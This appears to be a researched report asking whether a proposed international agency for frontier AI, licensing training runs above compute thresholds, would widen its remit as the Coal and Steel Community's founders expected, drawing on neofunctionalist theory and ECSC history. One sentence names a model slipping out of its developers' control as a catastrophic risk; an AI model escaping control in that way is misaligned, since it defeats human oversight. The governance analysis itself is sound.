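# Would an international body for frontier AI widen its remit as the Coal and Steel Community was expected to?

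## The Coal and Steel Community and the proposed body for frontier AI

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), founded by six West European states, governed its members' coal and steel markets from 1952 to 2002. It was the first institution of what became the European Union. Its founders deliberately chose a narrow field and hoped that cooperation would spread from there. One theory of integration holds that the economic ties between coal, steel and other industries made this likely. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have proposed an international agency with a similarly narrow remit over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such agency exists, so the ECSC has to serve as evidence of what can happen to a narrow remit over time.

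### The Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. From the start, he presented the plan both as action on "one limited but decisive point" and as "a first step in the federation of Europe" (full text on the European Union's page *Schuman Declaration May 1950*).

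The immediate problem was German heavy industry. According to a European Parliament history of the Community's founding, the Ruhr, a mining region in western Germany, held coking coal that steelmakers elsewhere in Europe needed, but in 1947 German steelworks were using all of it. French officials also feared that cartels would control German steel and that the steel would go into weapons, a worry that *The Monnet Plan*, from the Luxembourg archive on European integration CVCE, ranks above the others. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, Acheson (1950), the American secretary of state, summarised the memorandum behind the French cabinet's discussions. According to the memorandum, France and its neighbours had reached an impasse, and fear and uncertainty were holding up both French recovery and the creation of Europe.

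Schuman's proposal was timed for a meeting in London on 10 May, where the Western Allies were due to discuss letting Germany produce more. They had already set up an International Authority to divide the Ruhr's output between German use and export. Schuman had no settled position for the meeting until Jean Monnet, who ran France's reconstruction plan, supplied one. The European Parliament history explains that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had good reason to accept it, because it would replace foreign control of the Ruhr with an organisation in which Germany had much more say.

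Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the talks. Britain stayed out because its government would not accept the limit on national sovereignty. The six signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) in Paris on 18 April 1951. According to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, it came into force on 23 July 1952 and expired on 23 July 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term.

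The treaty created four institutions. The High Authority, the executive, had nine members who served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government. A Common Assembly of national parliamentarians could force all nine to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure. A Special Council of Ministers, with one minister from each state, had to approve many of the High Authority's more important measures. The three smallest countries had asked for the Council as a counterweight to France and Germany. A Court of Justice heard appeals from both states and firms.

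The ECSC was unusual because its High Authority dealt with companies directly. Under the treaty, it could demand information from a steelworks and send officials to check it, with the same powers as the national tax service. A firm that evaded these duties or knowingly gave false information faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. National authorities had to enforce the fine and could require no formality beyond a certificate that the decision was authentic. The High Authority also raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel production. The levy could not exceed 1% of average product value unless two-thirds of the Council agreed, and the rate rose from 0.3% in January 1953 to 0.9% that July.

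The High Authority also had broad powers over the market. It could strike down cartels, and firms needed its permission to merge. It could fix maximum or minimum prices after consulting the Council, and in a severe slump it could impose production quotas if the Council agreed. It had less power over governments that broke the rules. It could declare the breach and set a deadline, but then needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council to withhold payments or let the other members take countermeasures. The treaty did not affect the ownership of mines and mills, and it left most wage and foreign trade policy to the governments.

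An international body can grow in *scope*, the range of subjects on which it may act, or in *level of authority*, how much it may decide or enforce within that scope. The High Authority's scope would have grown if the six governments had also put it in charge of oil. Its level of authority would have grown, with no change in scope, if they had let it impose quotas on coal and steel without asking the Council. The distinction matters because a government may tolerate one kind of growth and refuse the other.

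The High Authority could bring about neither kind by itself. In situations the treaty had not provided for, the Authority could act only with the Council's unanimous consent, and only for purposes the treaty already named. A separate procedure allowed adjustments to its powers if experience or a deep economic or technical change made them necessary. These adjustments needed five-sixths of the Council, the approval of the Court and three-quarters of the votes in the Assembly, and they could not alter the Community's purposes. For anything larger, all six states had to ratify an amendment. So any move into a new field needed the governments' consent, whatever pressure the officials in Luxembourg felt or tried to create.

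The governments did make such a move, but by writing new treaties. On 25 March 1957 the same six states signed two treaties in Rome. One created the European Economic Community, with a general common market, and the other created Euratom, a community for atomic energy. Both treaties took effect on 1 January 1958, as CVCE's *The entry into force of the Rome Treaties* sets out, and unlike the ECSC treaty they had no time limit. The ECSC's own scope barely changed, but the six states now governed more subjects in common. Historians disagree about how much the ECSC contributed to this.

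### Frontier AI and the agency proposed for it

Developers train a frontier model by running vast numbers of calculations on large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train the model and later run it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so regulators can measure compute as a rough signal of what a new model can do before anyone has tested it. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which rules apply to a model.

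The best-known proposal for an international agency on this basis came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of its leaders at the time, published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. They argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. Companies might adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries might follow.

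The three authors also wanted to limit the agency's remit to existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Models below the threshold would be exempt from licences and audits. OpenAI had a commercial interest in light rules for ordinary products, but the reason it gave was that applying the same standards to weaker systems would reduce attention to the dangerous ones. The proposal is a short post, not a draft statute, and does not cover membership, voting, penalties or who would decide whether an issue fell within the agency's remit.

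Two months later, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities went into more detail, describing four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing resources. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to OpenAI's idea. It would set international safety standards and help states apply them, and it might also monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to finding and inspecting large data centres.

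Ho and colleagues were more doubtful than OpenAI. They expected states to be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring. They also saw a problem in deciding what the organisation should cover. Billions of people already used AI every day, which was never true of nuclear material, and models that had counted as frontier a year earlier were by then outdated and widely available. Their worry was mainly about which systems to include, whereas OpenAI's exclusion of speech was about which harms to include. A narrow AI agency needs both boundaries, and either can fail without the other. Moving the first changes how many developers the agency supervises, while moving the second changes its scope.

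A more recent proposal shows how easily the second boundary could be relaxed. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer argues for a body concerned only with catastrophe. It would exclude privacy, bias and market regulation, on the ground that states with different values will not agree about them. Yet Bayer also expects that the organisation could later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. These are close to the subjects left out to persuade rival states to join, so a government that joined for that reason would have cause to be wary.

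The *frontier-AI body* is a hypothetical agency that combines the main elements of these proposals:

- It sets compute thresholds for the training of AI models.
- It licenses training runs above a threshold, so that a developer may not begin one without its permission, and it inspects them to see that the developer keeps to the conditions.
- It may act only on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a mass scale, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that slips out of its developers' control.

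Ho and colleagues include licensing among the tools for monitoring compliance. Catastrophic risk is a somewhat wider category than OpenAI's existential risk, since an attack that killed a million people would count as catastrophic even if it did not threaten humanity as a whole. The body's scope excludes privacy, copyright, employment, market competition, political speech and every model below the threshold.

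On paper, the proposed body for frontier AI looks much like the ECSC's High Authority. Each has a narrow scope and a high level of authority, and each deals with firms as well as governments. Their tasks are very different, though. The 1951 treaty charged the ECSC with expanding production and let it offer benefits, including loans for investment and money to retrain workers who lost their jobs. The frontier AI body would exist to restrain an industry and sometimes to stop it, and would offer in return protection from disasters that may never happen.

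### International AI bodies at the end of 2026

The existing official international bodies have nothing like these powers. The newest belong to the United Nations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting in New York on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, with findings in seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's purpose as giving member states a shared base of evidence. That makes it similar to the Commission on Frontier AI, the mildest of the 2023 models.

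The second UN body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first brought governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups together in Geneva days after the panel reported. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed the two-day meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that new co-chairs were planning another by November. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can license a training run, enter a data centre or fine a company. Unlike the ECSC, which had considerable authority over two industries, they cover nearly everything AI touches and have almost no authority.

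Older efforts are not much stronger. Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, and early technical standards from the international standards organisations, but little oversight or certification. Binding rules for AI companies come from national governments and from the European Union, whose AI Office is the existing body most like the proposed one for frontier AI.

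Whether to replace this patchwork with one central agency is a separate debate that began before the current generation of models. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the record of other international regimes. They saw political weight as one advantage of a single agency, citing the World Trade Organization, whose rules have led negotiators of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures. Another was that poorer states would be spared the cost of following many forums. The disadvantages they identified were slowness (the round of trade talks that opened in 1986 took 91 months), a tendency to break under unexpected strain, and the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide membership. They thought policy coordination and states' freedom to choose the forum that suits them could count for or against centralisation. They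 concluded that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation.

### What a state would be joining

If states created the frontier-AI body with the powers and limits set out above, would pressure build to extend it into other fields, as the founders of the ECSC expected for theirs, and would governments give way?

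If the remit is likely to widen, a state that joins is committing to more than the proposed treaty says. Accepting inspectors for large training runs could lead years later to common rules on personal data, jobs or the military use of AI. A government that dislikes the prospect might stay out, as Britain did in 1950, or insist that every extension be ratified separately. One that wants those wider rules might join because it expects them to follow, and accept a limited treaty in the meantime.

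If the remit is likely to stay the same, joining is a smaller and more predictable bargain, and perhaps the only one that rival powers would sign. But the state would then need other forums to deal with most of AI's effects on its economy and politics. It would also have to ask whether a body that covers only large training runs can prevent catastrophes if the danger comes from a model below the threshold, or from the way a company uses an already licensed model.

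## What spillover means and when it happens

In the study of international organisations, "spillover" began as a specific claim about the ECSC, though people now use the word for almost any case in which one thing leads to another. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied the Community's early years in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and described an "expansive logic of sector integration". He argued that some industries depend on each other so heavily that governments cannot put one under common rules and leave the rest alone. A common market in coal and steel, for example, would work badly unless the six states also dealt with transport, because the coal had to be moved.

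The theory that grew out of this book is called neofunctionalism. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) recount in *Neofunctionalism* that Haas first thought spillover was more or less automatic. He expected a European political community to emerge before the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition period ended. It did not, and later versions of the theory are largely attempts to explain when spillover does and doesn't happen.

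Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community in *The Political Dynamics of European Economic Integration* (1963), defined spillover in a way that is easier to test. He said it occurs when states have adopted a goal and can secure it only by taking further action, which in turn creates a need for more action. He expected it only where the original task already depended on other fields and the member states had the will to continue.

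*Functional spillover* happens when a body cannot achieve its original goal without action in an area outside its remit. Suppose the frontier-AI body licenses a model that, despite its safeguards, can help someone design a dangerous virus. Laboratories can buy DNA from companies that make it to order. If the body cannot prevent a catastrophe unless those companies check their customers' orders, its goal requires action in biotechnology, and there is functional spillover. If it could deal with the danger by demanding better safeguards in the model, there would be none, however useful the DNA checks might be.

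Scholars have used "spillover" both for the pressure to integrate further and for the integration that may follow. Because that pressure often produces no further integration, this report calls the pressure "functional spillover" and uses "widening" for the integration that follows if governments give in to it.

### Where the pressure comes from

A link between two fields has no effect until somebody notices it and acts on it. Haas expected this to come mainly from interest groups, as companies, trade unions and political parties that dealt with a common body found it useful and started taking their problems there. Lindberg paid more attention to national officials, who met so often in the European Economic Community's committees that they might begin to look for joint solutions out of habit. Later writers called this kind of pressure *political spillover*.

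The European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, pressed for the European single market, which the member states planned to complete by the end of 1992. Niemann and Schmitter point out that the gains were large and easy to see, since a company would rather follow one set of rules than twelve. But business groups showed little interest when governments discussed giving the Community more power over trade in services in 1996 and 1997. The stakes seemed smaller, and the rules of world trade were so complicated that companies had trouble working out what they would gain.

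The common body's own staff can also press for further integration, which is called *cultivated spillover*. Haas thought officials like those of the High Authority could achieve more than the least that every government would accept, by assembling packages in which each government gave way on one subject and gained on another. According to Niemann and Schmitter, the European Commission has done this best when it was united, had allies among interest groups and powerful member states, and knew when to stop pushing.

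Philippe Schmitter (2002), a former student of Haas who has revised the theory twice, is less confident about officials. He concludes in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* that the Commission promoted spillover only occasionally, and that much depended on who was its president and which governments backed that person. A founding treaty that gives an AI body a secretariat cannot guarantee that its officials will be talented.

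Pressure can also come from outside events. Early neofunctionalists wrote little about them, a gap that Haas himself came to see as serious. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, and West European governments began to cooperate more closely on their currencies. A disaster caused by a model trained in a country outside the frontier-AI body might similarly lead its members to cooperate more closely, but it might also divide them, because governments often react to the same shock in different ways.

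### What does not count as spillover

AI could affect the economy in many ways, very few of which are spillover. If a licence condition delays a new model by three months, for example, software companies may lose sales and their customers may have to wait. These losses and delays do not stop the body from preventing catastrophes, so they give no functional reason to put it in charge of software markets.

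An agency may also grow because its staff want it to. The AI body's officials might, for example, start issuing guidance on the use of chatbots in schools, although nothing had gone wrong in their work on catastrophes. Schmitter rules such cases out because he does not count a change in an organisation's role as a functional consequence unless tension rose first. Cultivated spillover is hard to distinguish from this in practice, because ambitious officials tend to describe what they want as necessary. One useful check is whether anyone outside the secretariat had noticed the problem before the officials offered to solve it.

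Finally, governments may sign a wider treaty because they wanted one all along. If the founders of an AI body shared Bayer's expectation of later branches and acted on it, they would be carrying out a plan in stages, and spillover would not be needed to explain the wider treaty. The same difficulty applies to the ECSC, which Schuman meant as a first step. In either case, the order of the treaties would not show that the first caused the second.

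### The ways governments can respond

When a problem falls outside a body's remit, its members can respond in several ways. The distinction between the scope and level of a body's authority helps to sort these responses. *The Study of Regional Integration* (Haas, 1970) credits this distinction to Schmitter's article *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration* (1969). *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (Schmitter, 1970) then treated spillover as one strategy among several. The table applies the main strategies to the problem of made-to-order DNA.

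| Outcome | Scope of the AI body | Its level of authority | What the member states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening (Schmitter's "spillover") | Grows | Usually grows too | They let the body license DNA companies and fine those that do not check orders. |
| Build-up | Stays the same | Grows | They let the body fine AI developers whose models help with dangerous viruses. |
| Spill-around | Stays the same | Stays the same | They set up a separate organisation for DNA companies. |
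| Encapsulation | Stays the same | Stays the same | They leave the body to license training runs, and each deals with DNA companies at home. |
| Spill-back | Shrinks or stays the same | Shrinks or stays the same, but at least one shrinks | They take back the power to license and leave the body to publish advice. |

Spill-around adds to the subjects that the states handle together without changing the original body. Schmitter also describes "muddle-about", in which governments try to keep cooperation going without altering its institutions. This looks the same as encapsulation when measured by scope and authority, although the members may be much less satisfied.

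Schmitter calls encapsulation "the normal outcome" of cooperation between states and treats widening as the exception. A typical organisation provides a modest service to a small group of clients, who grow wary of risking it for larger but less certain benefits. Its staff become attached to their procedures, and outsiders get used to the organisation. Schmitter does not measure how often this happens and refers only to hundreds or perhaps thousands of such arrangements. The judgement still deserves weight because it draws on Europe and on research into Latin American schemes that failed to develop.

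A successful body may be less likely to widen its remit than a disappointing one. In Schmitter's model, satisfied governments have no reason to reconsider the arrangement, so they eventually settle for leaving it as it is, which he calls encapsulation. Moderately dissatisfied governments may give the body new subjects or more authority in the hope of better results, while very dissatisfied ones are more likely to take powers away. A frontier-AI body that prevented every catastrophe within its remit might therefore keep the same remit for decades, and one that failed badly might not last long enough to gain a larger one.

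Schmitter thinks that once a body has come out of several crises with more authority, widening its remit becomes the most likely response to the next one. By 2002 he counted as many as five such rounds in European integration, none of which had ended in encapsulation. A new AI body would not have been through any. Its members would still distrust one another, and they would find it easier to withdraw than they would later.

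### Four questions about any new field

Niemann and Schmitter set out conditions that make functional spillover more likely to change what governments do. The original goal has to be important to them, its dependence on the other field has to be strong, and they have to find the pressure compelling. These conditions explain why states might act together on a new subject, but not why they would hand it to the body they already have. Schmitter considers spill-around a particularly easy choice, so the comparison with a separate body needs a question of its own. That makes four:

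1. Do the member governments care a great deal about the body's original goal?
2. Does reaching that goal depend heavily on action in the other field?
3. Do governments, and the people who influence them, find the case for that action compelling?
4. Would extending this body serve them better than creating another?

Functional spillover would widen the frontier-AI body's remit only if all four answers were yes. If governments care about preventing catastrophes and are convinced that DNA companies must check their orders, but believe health officials would supervise the checks better than the body would, the likely result is spill-around. If experts see the need for checks and governments do not, the body probably stays encapsulated. If the goal does not really depend on DNA companies, governments may still extend the body to cover them, because they wrongly believe it does or for an unrelated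 reason. Interest groups, officials and outside events matter mainly because they can change governments' minds.

Showing that governments found the pressure to widen a body compelling requires evidence from before the decision, such as cabinet papers or early negotiating positions. Inferring it from the fact that they widened the body would be circular. In 1970 Haas put "compellingness" on a list of "mythical animals" that scholars should stop talking about, because they used such terms whenever their usual variables failed to explain a result.

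Spillover may be harder to start than to keep going. Niemann and Schmitter cite the political scientist Paul Pierson, who counted the possible links between subjects under common rules. With *n* subjects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four subjects have six possible links and eight have twenty-eight. A body with one subject has none, so all the pressure on it to widen its remit has to come from fields that someone else governs. The formula gives every link equal weight, though one strong link may matter more than twenty weak ones. Still, it suggests that a very narrow body starts at a disadvantage if its founders hope it will grow.

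### How free movement led to common visa and asylum rules

Niemann and Schmitter's main example of strong functional pressure comes from the single market, which was meant to let people as well as goods move freely between member states. Governments cared a great deal about completing this market. Free movement of people affected citizens' lives more directly than the other parts of the plan, and the Commission argued in 1985 that the market would not work properly without it.

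Free movement meant giving up checks at the borders between members, so anyone who entered one country could travel on to the others. Each government therefore depended on how its neighbours guarded the outer frontier and whom they gave visas to. Asylum policy raised a similar problem. Strict rules in one state would achieve little if a neighbour's rules were generous, and officials feared that people refused by one country would apply in the next.

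The Commission and the governments overwhelmingly accepted this reasoning, but Europe's internal borders had always been easy to cross, so removing the checks probably made less difference than they assumed. Niemann and Schmitter suggest that belief in the link was stronger than the facts justified. With AI, governments might likewise widen a body's remit because of a doubtful connection that everyone believes in, or they might ignore a real one that only specialists understand.

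Governments accepted that they had to act together years before they agreed that the Community should be in charge. In 1985 five of the Community's ten members signed the Schengen Agreement, which provided for the gradual removal of checks at their shared borders and stood outside the Community's treaties. This looks like what Schmitter calls spill-around. The Schengen rules became part of EU law only in 1999, when the Treaty of Amsterdam took effect and gave the Community broad powers over visas, asylum and immigration.

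The negotiations that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam also show how fear of spillover can stop governments from taking a first step. Several governments saw benefits in a proposal to bring trade in services under the Community's common trade policy, but some worried that the Commission would use its new power over foreign trade to open up services markets inside the Community and to regulate subjects that belonged to the member states. The Council's legal service thought this likely, and the governments rejected the proposal. Niemann and Schmitter treat this fear as one of several causes, because business also gave the proposal little support and the Commission pushed too hard.

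They conclude that functional spillover works only if governments fail to foresee where a first step will lead, or foresee it and think the step worth taking anyway. Given seventy years of European history, states negotiating over a frontier-AI body could hardly claim to be unaware that its remit might widen. The more they value protection from catastrophe, the more risk of later widening they should be willing to accept.

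### The case that governments were in control all along

The main rival to neofunctionalism is intergovernmentalism, which holds that governments widen a common body's remit only when doing so serves their own interests. Stanley Hoffmann, one of its early proponents, argued in 1964 that Haas had underestimated nationalism and governments' attachment to their sovereignty. The next year France's president, Charles de Gaulle, began a boycott of Community meetings that effectively paralysed the institutions until 1966. This "empty chair" crisis did lasting damage to the idea that integration would proceed by itself.

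Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist, developed a fuller version in the 1990s. Governments take their aims from groups at home, often producers with something to gain or lose. They then bargain, and those that need an agreement least can usually get more of what they want. They give powers to a common body mainly to make it harder for anyone to go back on the deal. *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* argues that neofunctionalist claims about EU history tend to fail when stated precisely. Unintended spillover rarely shaped what governments wanted, and supranational officials were rarely decisive. Moravcsik also complains that early neofunctionalism was too vague for any evidence to refute it.

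Haas conceded much to the critics. He declared the theory obsolete in the mid-1970s, although by 2004 he thought later revisions had revived it. Other neofunctionalists reply that crises like the empty chair did not stop the European institutions from gaining tasks and authority in the long run. This reply is not very convincing without a time limit, since almost any pause may end eventually.

Their better reply is Haas's argument that membership of the ECSC changed how interest groups, and later governments, understood what was good for them. If he is right, saying that governments widened a body because it suited them doesn't explain why it had come to suit them. Schmitter goes further and argues that the two theories would be almost indistinguishable if Moravcsik accepted that transnational companies and associations influence governments through domestic politics.

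Schmitter also says what would disprove the functionalist assumption, for example a finding that tensions arose and governments neither tried to compensate for them nor looked for alternatives. This answers part of Moravcsik's complaint. But a theory that allows for widening, build-up, spill-around, encapsulation and spill-back is compatible with most of what governments might do, so it is only useful if it can predict which of these will happen.

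Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists agree that governments have to consent, so a signed treaty widening the remit is consistent with both theories. What the governments wanted before the first body existed is better evidence. Suppose the members of the frontier-AI body later agree on common rules for DNA companies. If they had been asking for such rules for years, intergovernmentalism explains the result well enough. If they had opposed the rules and changed their minds only after a licensed model contributed to an attack, the neofunctionalist explanation looks better.

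If countries outside the body came to want the same rules as members at the same time, the members probably did not change their minds because of their experience inside it. The order in which subjects come under common rules can also help distinguish neofunctionalism from Moravcsik's account. Neofunctionalists should expect governments to start with the fields on which the original goal depends most. On Moravcsik's account, governments should start where powerful domestic groups have the most to gain, even if the connection with the original goal is slight. Often these will be the same fields, in which case the order doesn't help distinguish the two accounts.

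Moravcsik argues that research on the EU has suffered from selection bias. A study of only the successful extensions would make spillover seem much more reliable than it is. A fair test of the ECSC must also include fields that were closely tied to coal and steel but that governments kept under national control.

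## What the coal and steel linkages did

Coal and steel depended on at least four fields that the six governments had largely kept for themselves: transport, taxation, labour and the fuels that competed with coal. If spillover worked as Haas first described it, trouble in these fields should have led governments to give the High Authority more to do. Trouble arose in all four, but the governments usually dealt with it in other ways.

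### Freight rates

Coal and iron ore are heavy and cheap, so transport costs mattered a great deal. The ECSC High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953), published a month before the common market for coal opened, put transport at 20 to 25% of the price of rolled steel delivered to the customer. Railways carried most of the traffic, and each country adjusted its rail rates to favour its own industry. Sending ore from Sancy, in Lorraine, cost 631 French francs a tonne for the 284 km to northern France, but 850 for the 211 km to Belgium. Coke from the Ruhr cost more to send 363 km to a steelworks in Lorraine than 562 km to one in Bavaria.

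Some of the difference came from special rates that railways offered only to domestic customers. Crossing a border also added to the cost, because each railway charged its highest rate for the first kilometres and started its scale again when a wagon arrived from another country.

The treaty required equal transport rates for customers in comparable positions, whichever member country the goods came from or were going to, but otherwise left transport policy to the states. A convention attached to the treaty gave experts three months to deal with open discrimination and two years for the harder work of setting through rates for international journeys and bringing the national systems closer together.

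The High Authority argued that no country could reform its rates alone, because its own industry would suffer while its neighbours kept their advantages. "Only a supranational authority is capable of satisfactorily solving this kind of problem," it concluded. The officials were asking governments to carry out a duty already in the treaty, although their argument sounds like cultivated spillover.

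In January and February 1953 the High Authority requested and obtained twelve changes to railway tariffs. Fohrmann (1953), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Transports*, told the Common Assembly that the governments had altered the rates themselves and the High Authority had not needed to use its powers.

The new rates were fairer but still far from equal. According to the High Authority's *Activities of the Community* (1953), the charge for sending ore from Sancy to Belgium fell to 784 francs, while the charge to northern France rose to 654. Per kilometre, the Belgian journey still cost about 60% more. Three neighbouring steelworks in Belgium, Luxembourg and France sent their products almost the same distance to the port of Antwerp. The highest of their three rates had been 72% above the lowest, and the reform reduced this gap to 32%. The High Authority blamed the remaining gap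 on charges starting afresh at each border.

Governments gave up fairly little by agreeing to these changes, since only 13 to 15% of the Community's coal and steel traffic crossed a border. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, argue that openly discriminatory rules were easy to remove in the 1950s because steelmakers mostly served their home markets. Less obvious discrimination continued, and they cite the economist William Diebold, whose 1959 study of the Community found that rail rates still gave local producers a hidden subsidy.

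### Turnover taxes

All six countries had turnover taxes, which fell on the full value of goods each time one firm sold them to another. France also had a production tax of almost 16%. The treaty abolished customs duties on coal and steel within the Community but left these taxes to the governments, so steel that crossed a border duty-free still passed from one tax system to another.

Steel sold across a border could be taxed in two ways. Under the *origin principle*, the producing country taxes the steel, wherever the buyer is. Under the *destination principle*, the producing country refunds or waives its tax on exports, and the buyer's country charges its own. Sinn (1990), in *Tax harmonization and tax competition in Europe*, describes the destination principle as a way to stop tax differences from determining who trades what.

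Suppose a French mill and a German mill can each sell a tonne of steel for 100 before tax. France taxes the sale at 15% and Germany at 5%. These figures are invented, and they leave out transport. The buyer's invoice would then be:

| Sale | Taxed at destination | Taxed at origin |
|---|---|---|
| French steel to a French buyer | 115 | 115 |
| German steel to a French buyer | 115 | 105 |
| French steel to a German buyer | 105 | 115 |
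| German steel to a German buyer | 105 | 105 |

If steel is taxed at its destination, neither mill has an advantage in either country. But French steel becomes 10 cheaper when it goes to Germany, and German steel becomes 10 more expensive when it goes to France. To a German steelmaker, this looks very much like a French export subsidy combined with a French tariff. If steel is taxed at its origin, crossing the border doesn't change its price, but the German mill undercuts the French one by 10 in both countries without being any more efficient.

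Germany wanted taxation at origin, while France wanted it at destination. According to *Der Stand der wirtschaftlichen Integration Europas im Sommer 1953* (1953), a German trade-union monthly's survey of European integration that summer, Germany considered export refunds and import levies incompatible with the treaty because a common market should have no exports or imports within it.

Turnover taxes made the dispute harder to settle because some of the tax was hidden in a mill's costs. If a German mill had bought materials on which other firms had already paid tax, its price before the final tax might be 104 instead of 100. After the 5% German levy, a German buyer would pay about 109 for that mill's steel, but 105 for French steel that had received a full tax refund. The High Authority had noticed this problem in January 1953, but it still preferred the destination principle and thought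 that distortions among the six countries were limited overall.

The common market for steel was due to open in April, two months after the one for coal, which opened on 10 February. On 5 March the High Authority appointed a committee of economists, chaired by Jan Tinbergen of the Netherlands, to examine the tax question. Among other things, it asked them how each principle would affect the common market, and whether any country refunded more tax to its exporters than they had paid. The High Authority's *Establishment of the common market for steel* (1953) explains that the opening was delayed to 1 May to give the committee time to work. The committee submitted its *Report on the problems raised by the different turnover tax systems* (1953) on 8 April.

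The High Authority sided with France. It ruled that sellers could not charge buyers for a tax that the sellers were exempt from or could reclaim, which kept the destination principle in place. It also asked the governments to review the effects of their turnover taxes by the end of the year. It could only propose a better system, because the governments still controlled taxation.

Germany had a quicker remedy. On 5 May its parliament passed a law allowing the levy on imports to rise from 4% to as much as 12%, with only the Communists voting against it. Germany then decided not to take the High Authority to court. So the first response to the pressure from taxation was a higher import charge in one member state.

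The trade-union monthly instead argued that only a common tax system for all six countries could solve the problem, and that integrating one sector at a time could not work. There is a good economic reason for this. If France taxed all its goods at origin, a cheaper franc or lower wages could in time offset its high taxes. If it taxed only coal and steel that way, the exchange rate could not adjust to suit two industries, and French mills would remain at a disadvantage.

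The member states eventually replaced their turnover taxes with value added tax (VAT) in the 1960s, according to the European Commission (2016). Time magazine reported that the Commission of the European Economic Community (EEC) proposed a single system. Under VAT a firm deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases, so officials know how much tax a product contains. According to a European Parliament paper, the members chose VAT because it let them remove one country's tax accurately and apply another's.

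This looks like functional spillover, but mostly from the EEC's own market. Once the EEC began to remove tariffs on all goods, differences in turnover tax distorted trade in all of them. The members would have had this problem even if the ECSC had never existed, though the steel dispute gave them an early example of it.

### Wages and the movement of workers

The High Authority could intervene if a firm or a state used low pay to compete, which was the main exception to national control of wages. The treaty also required members to let skilled coal and steel workers from the other five countries take jobs, subject only to health and public order restrictions.

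Differences in labour costs could in theory have produced strong pressure for common social policies, since a mine that paid high pension contributions had to compete with one that paid less. But in January 1953 the High Authority argued that a high share of social charges in labour costs was not in itself a distortion, because countries divided workers' pay differently between wages and benefits. It saw a problem only if an industry paid much more or much less into the benefits system than its own workers received. It expected wages to become more equal as workers moved and production grew, and did not ask for power to set them.

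Free movement ran into more practical obstacles. The six countries defined skilled trades differently, and a miner who moved abroad might lose pension or insurance rights. Housing was also short. The High Authority estimated that nearly a fifth of the Community's workers had inadequate housing or none, and that at least 140,000 new homes were needed. Governments were used to admitting foreign workers only when labour was scarce, and they were usually the first to lose their jobs when demand fell.

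By April 1953 the High Authority had set up a working party to define the trades and find ways of filling vacancies across borders. It had also listed the problems that an agreement on social security for migrant miners would have to solve, and planned to suggest a common procedure to the governments. Its studies of wages and conditions later gave unions arguments for better retraining and compensation. None of this work gave the High Authority power over national labour policy.

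Governments could be slow to give way even when the law was against them. Germany, for example, paid its miners a bonus that lowered its coal industry's labour costs. Dutch coal producers challenged the bonus in 1956 and the Community's Court of Justice ruled it illegal in 1961, but Alter and Steinberg report that Germany did not repeal it until 1964.

### Competing fuels

The treaty's drafters were worried about a shortage of coal. In 1952 the Community had to import about 16.4 million tonnes from the United States, according to the High Authority's *Changes in the markets for coal, iron ore and scrap metal (1952–1953)*. This coal cost $6 a tonne at the mine, but shipping it to Europe added more than $20. The High Authority wanted to replace it by mining more coking coal and making better use of other grades.

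The coal shortage then turned into a surplus. European mines had to compete with plentiful American coal, which had become cheaper to ship, and with oil, which was outside the High Authority's remit. The treaty gave the Authority little control over cheap fuel from outside the Community and did not stop governments from subsidising coal from non-member countries. When unsold coal piled up at the end of the 1950s, the High Authority asked for emergency powers and the Council refused.

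A change in a neighbouring field can weaken a body's original purpose as well as give it a reason to extend its remit. A body that plans for coal can hardly ignore the price of oil, so anyone looking for spillover would expect the link between the two to be one of the strongest. But cheap American coal also made the ECSC less necessary. France had wanted the Community largely to secure coking coal from the Ruhr, and the historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg cite, found that this access mattered little in the end.

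As in spill-around, the six created a new organisation, Euratom, to oversee common rules on atomic energy instead of extending the High Authority's remit.

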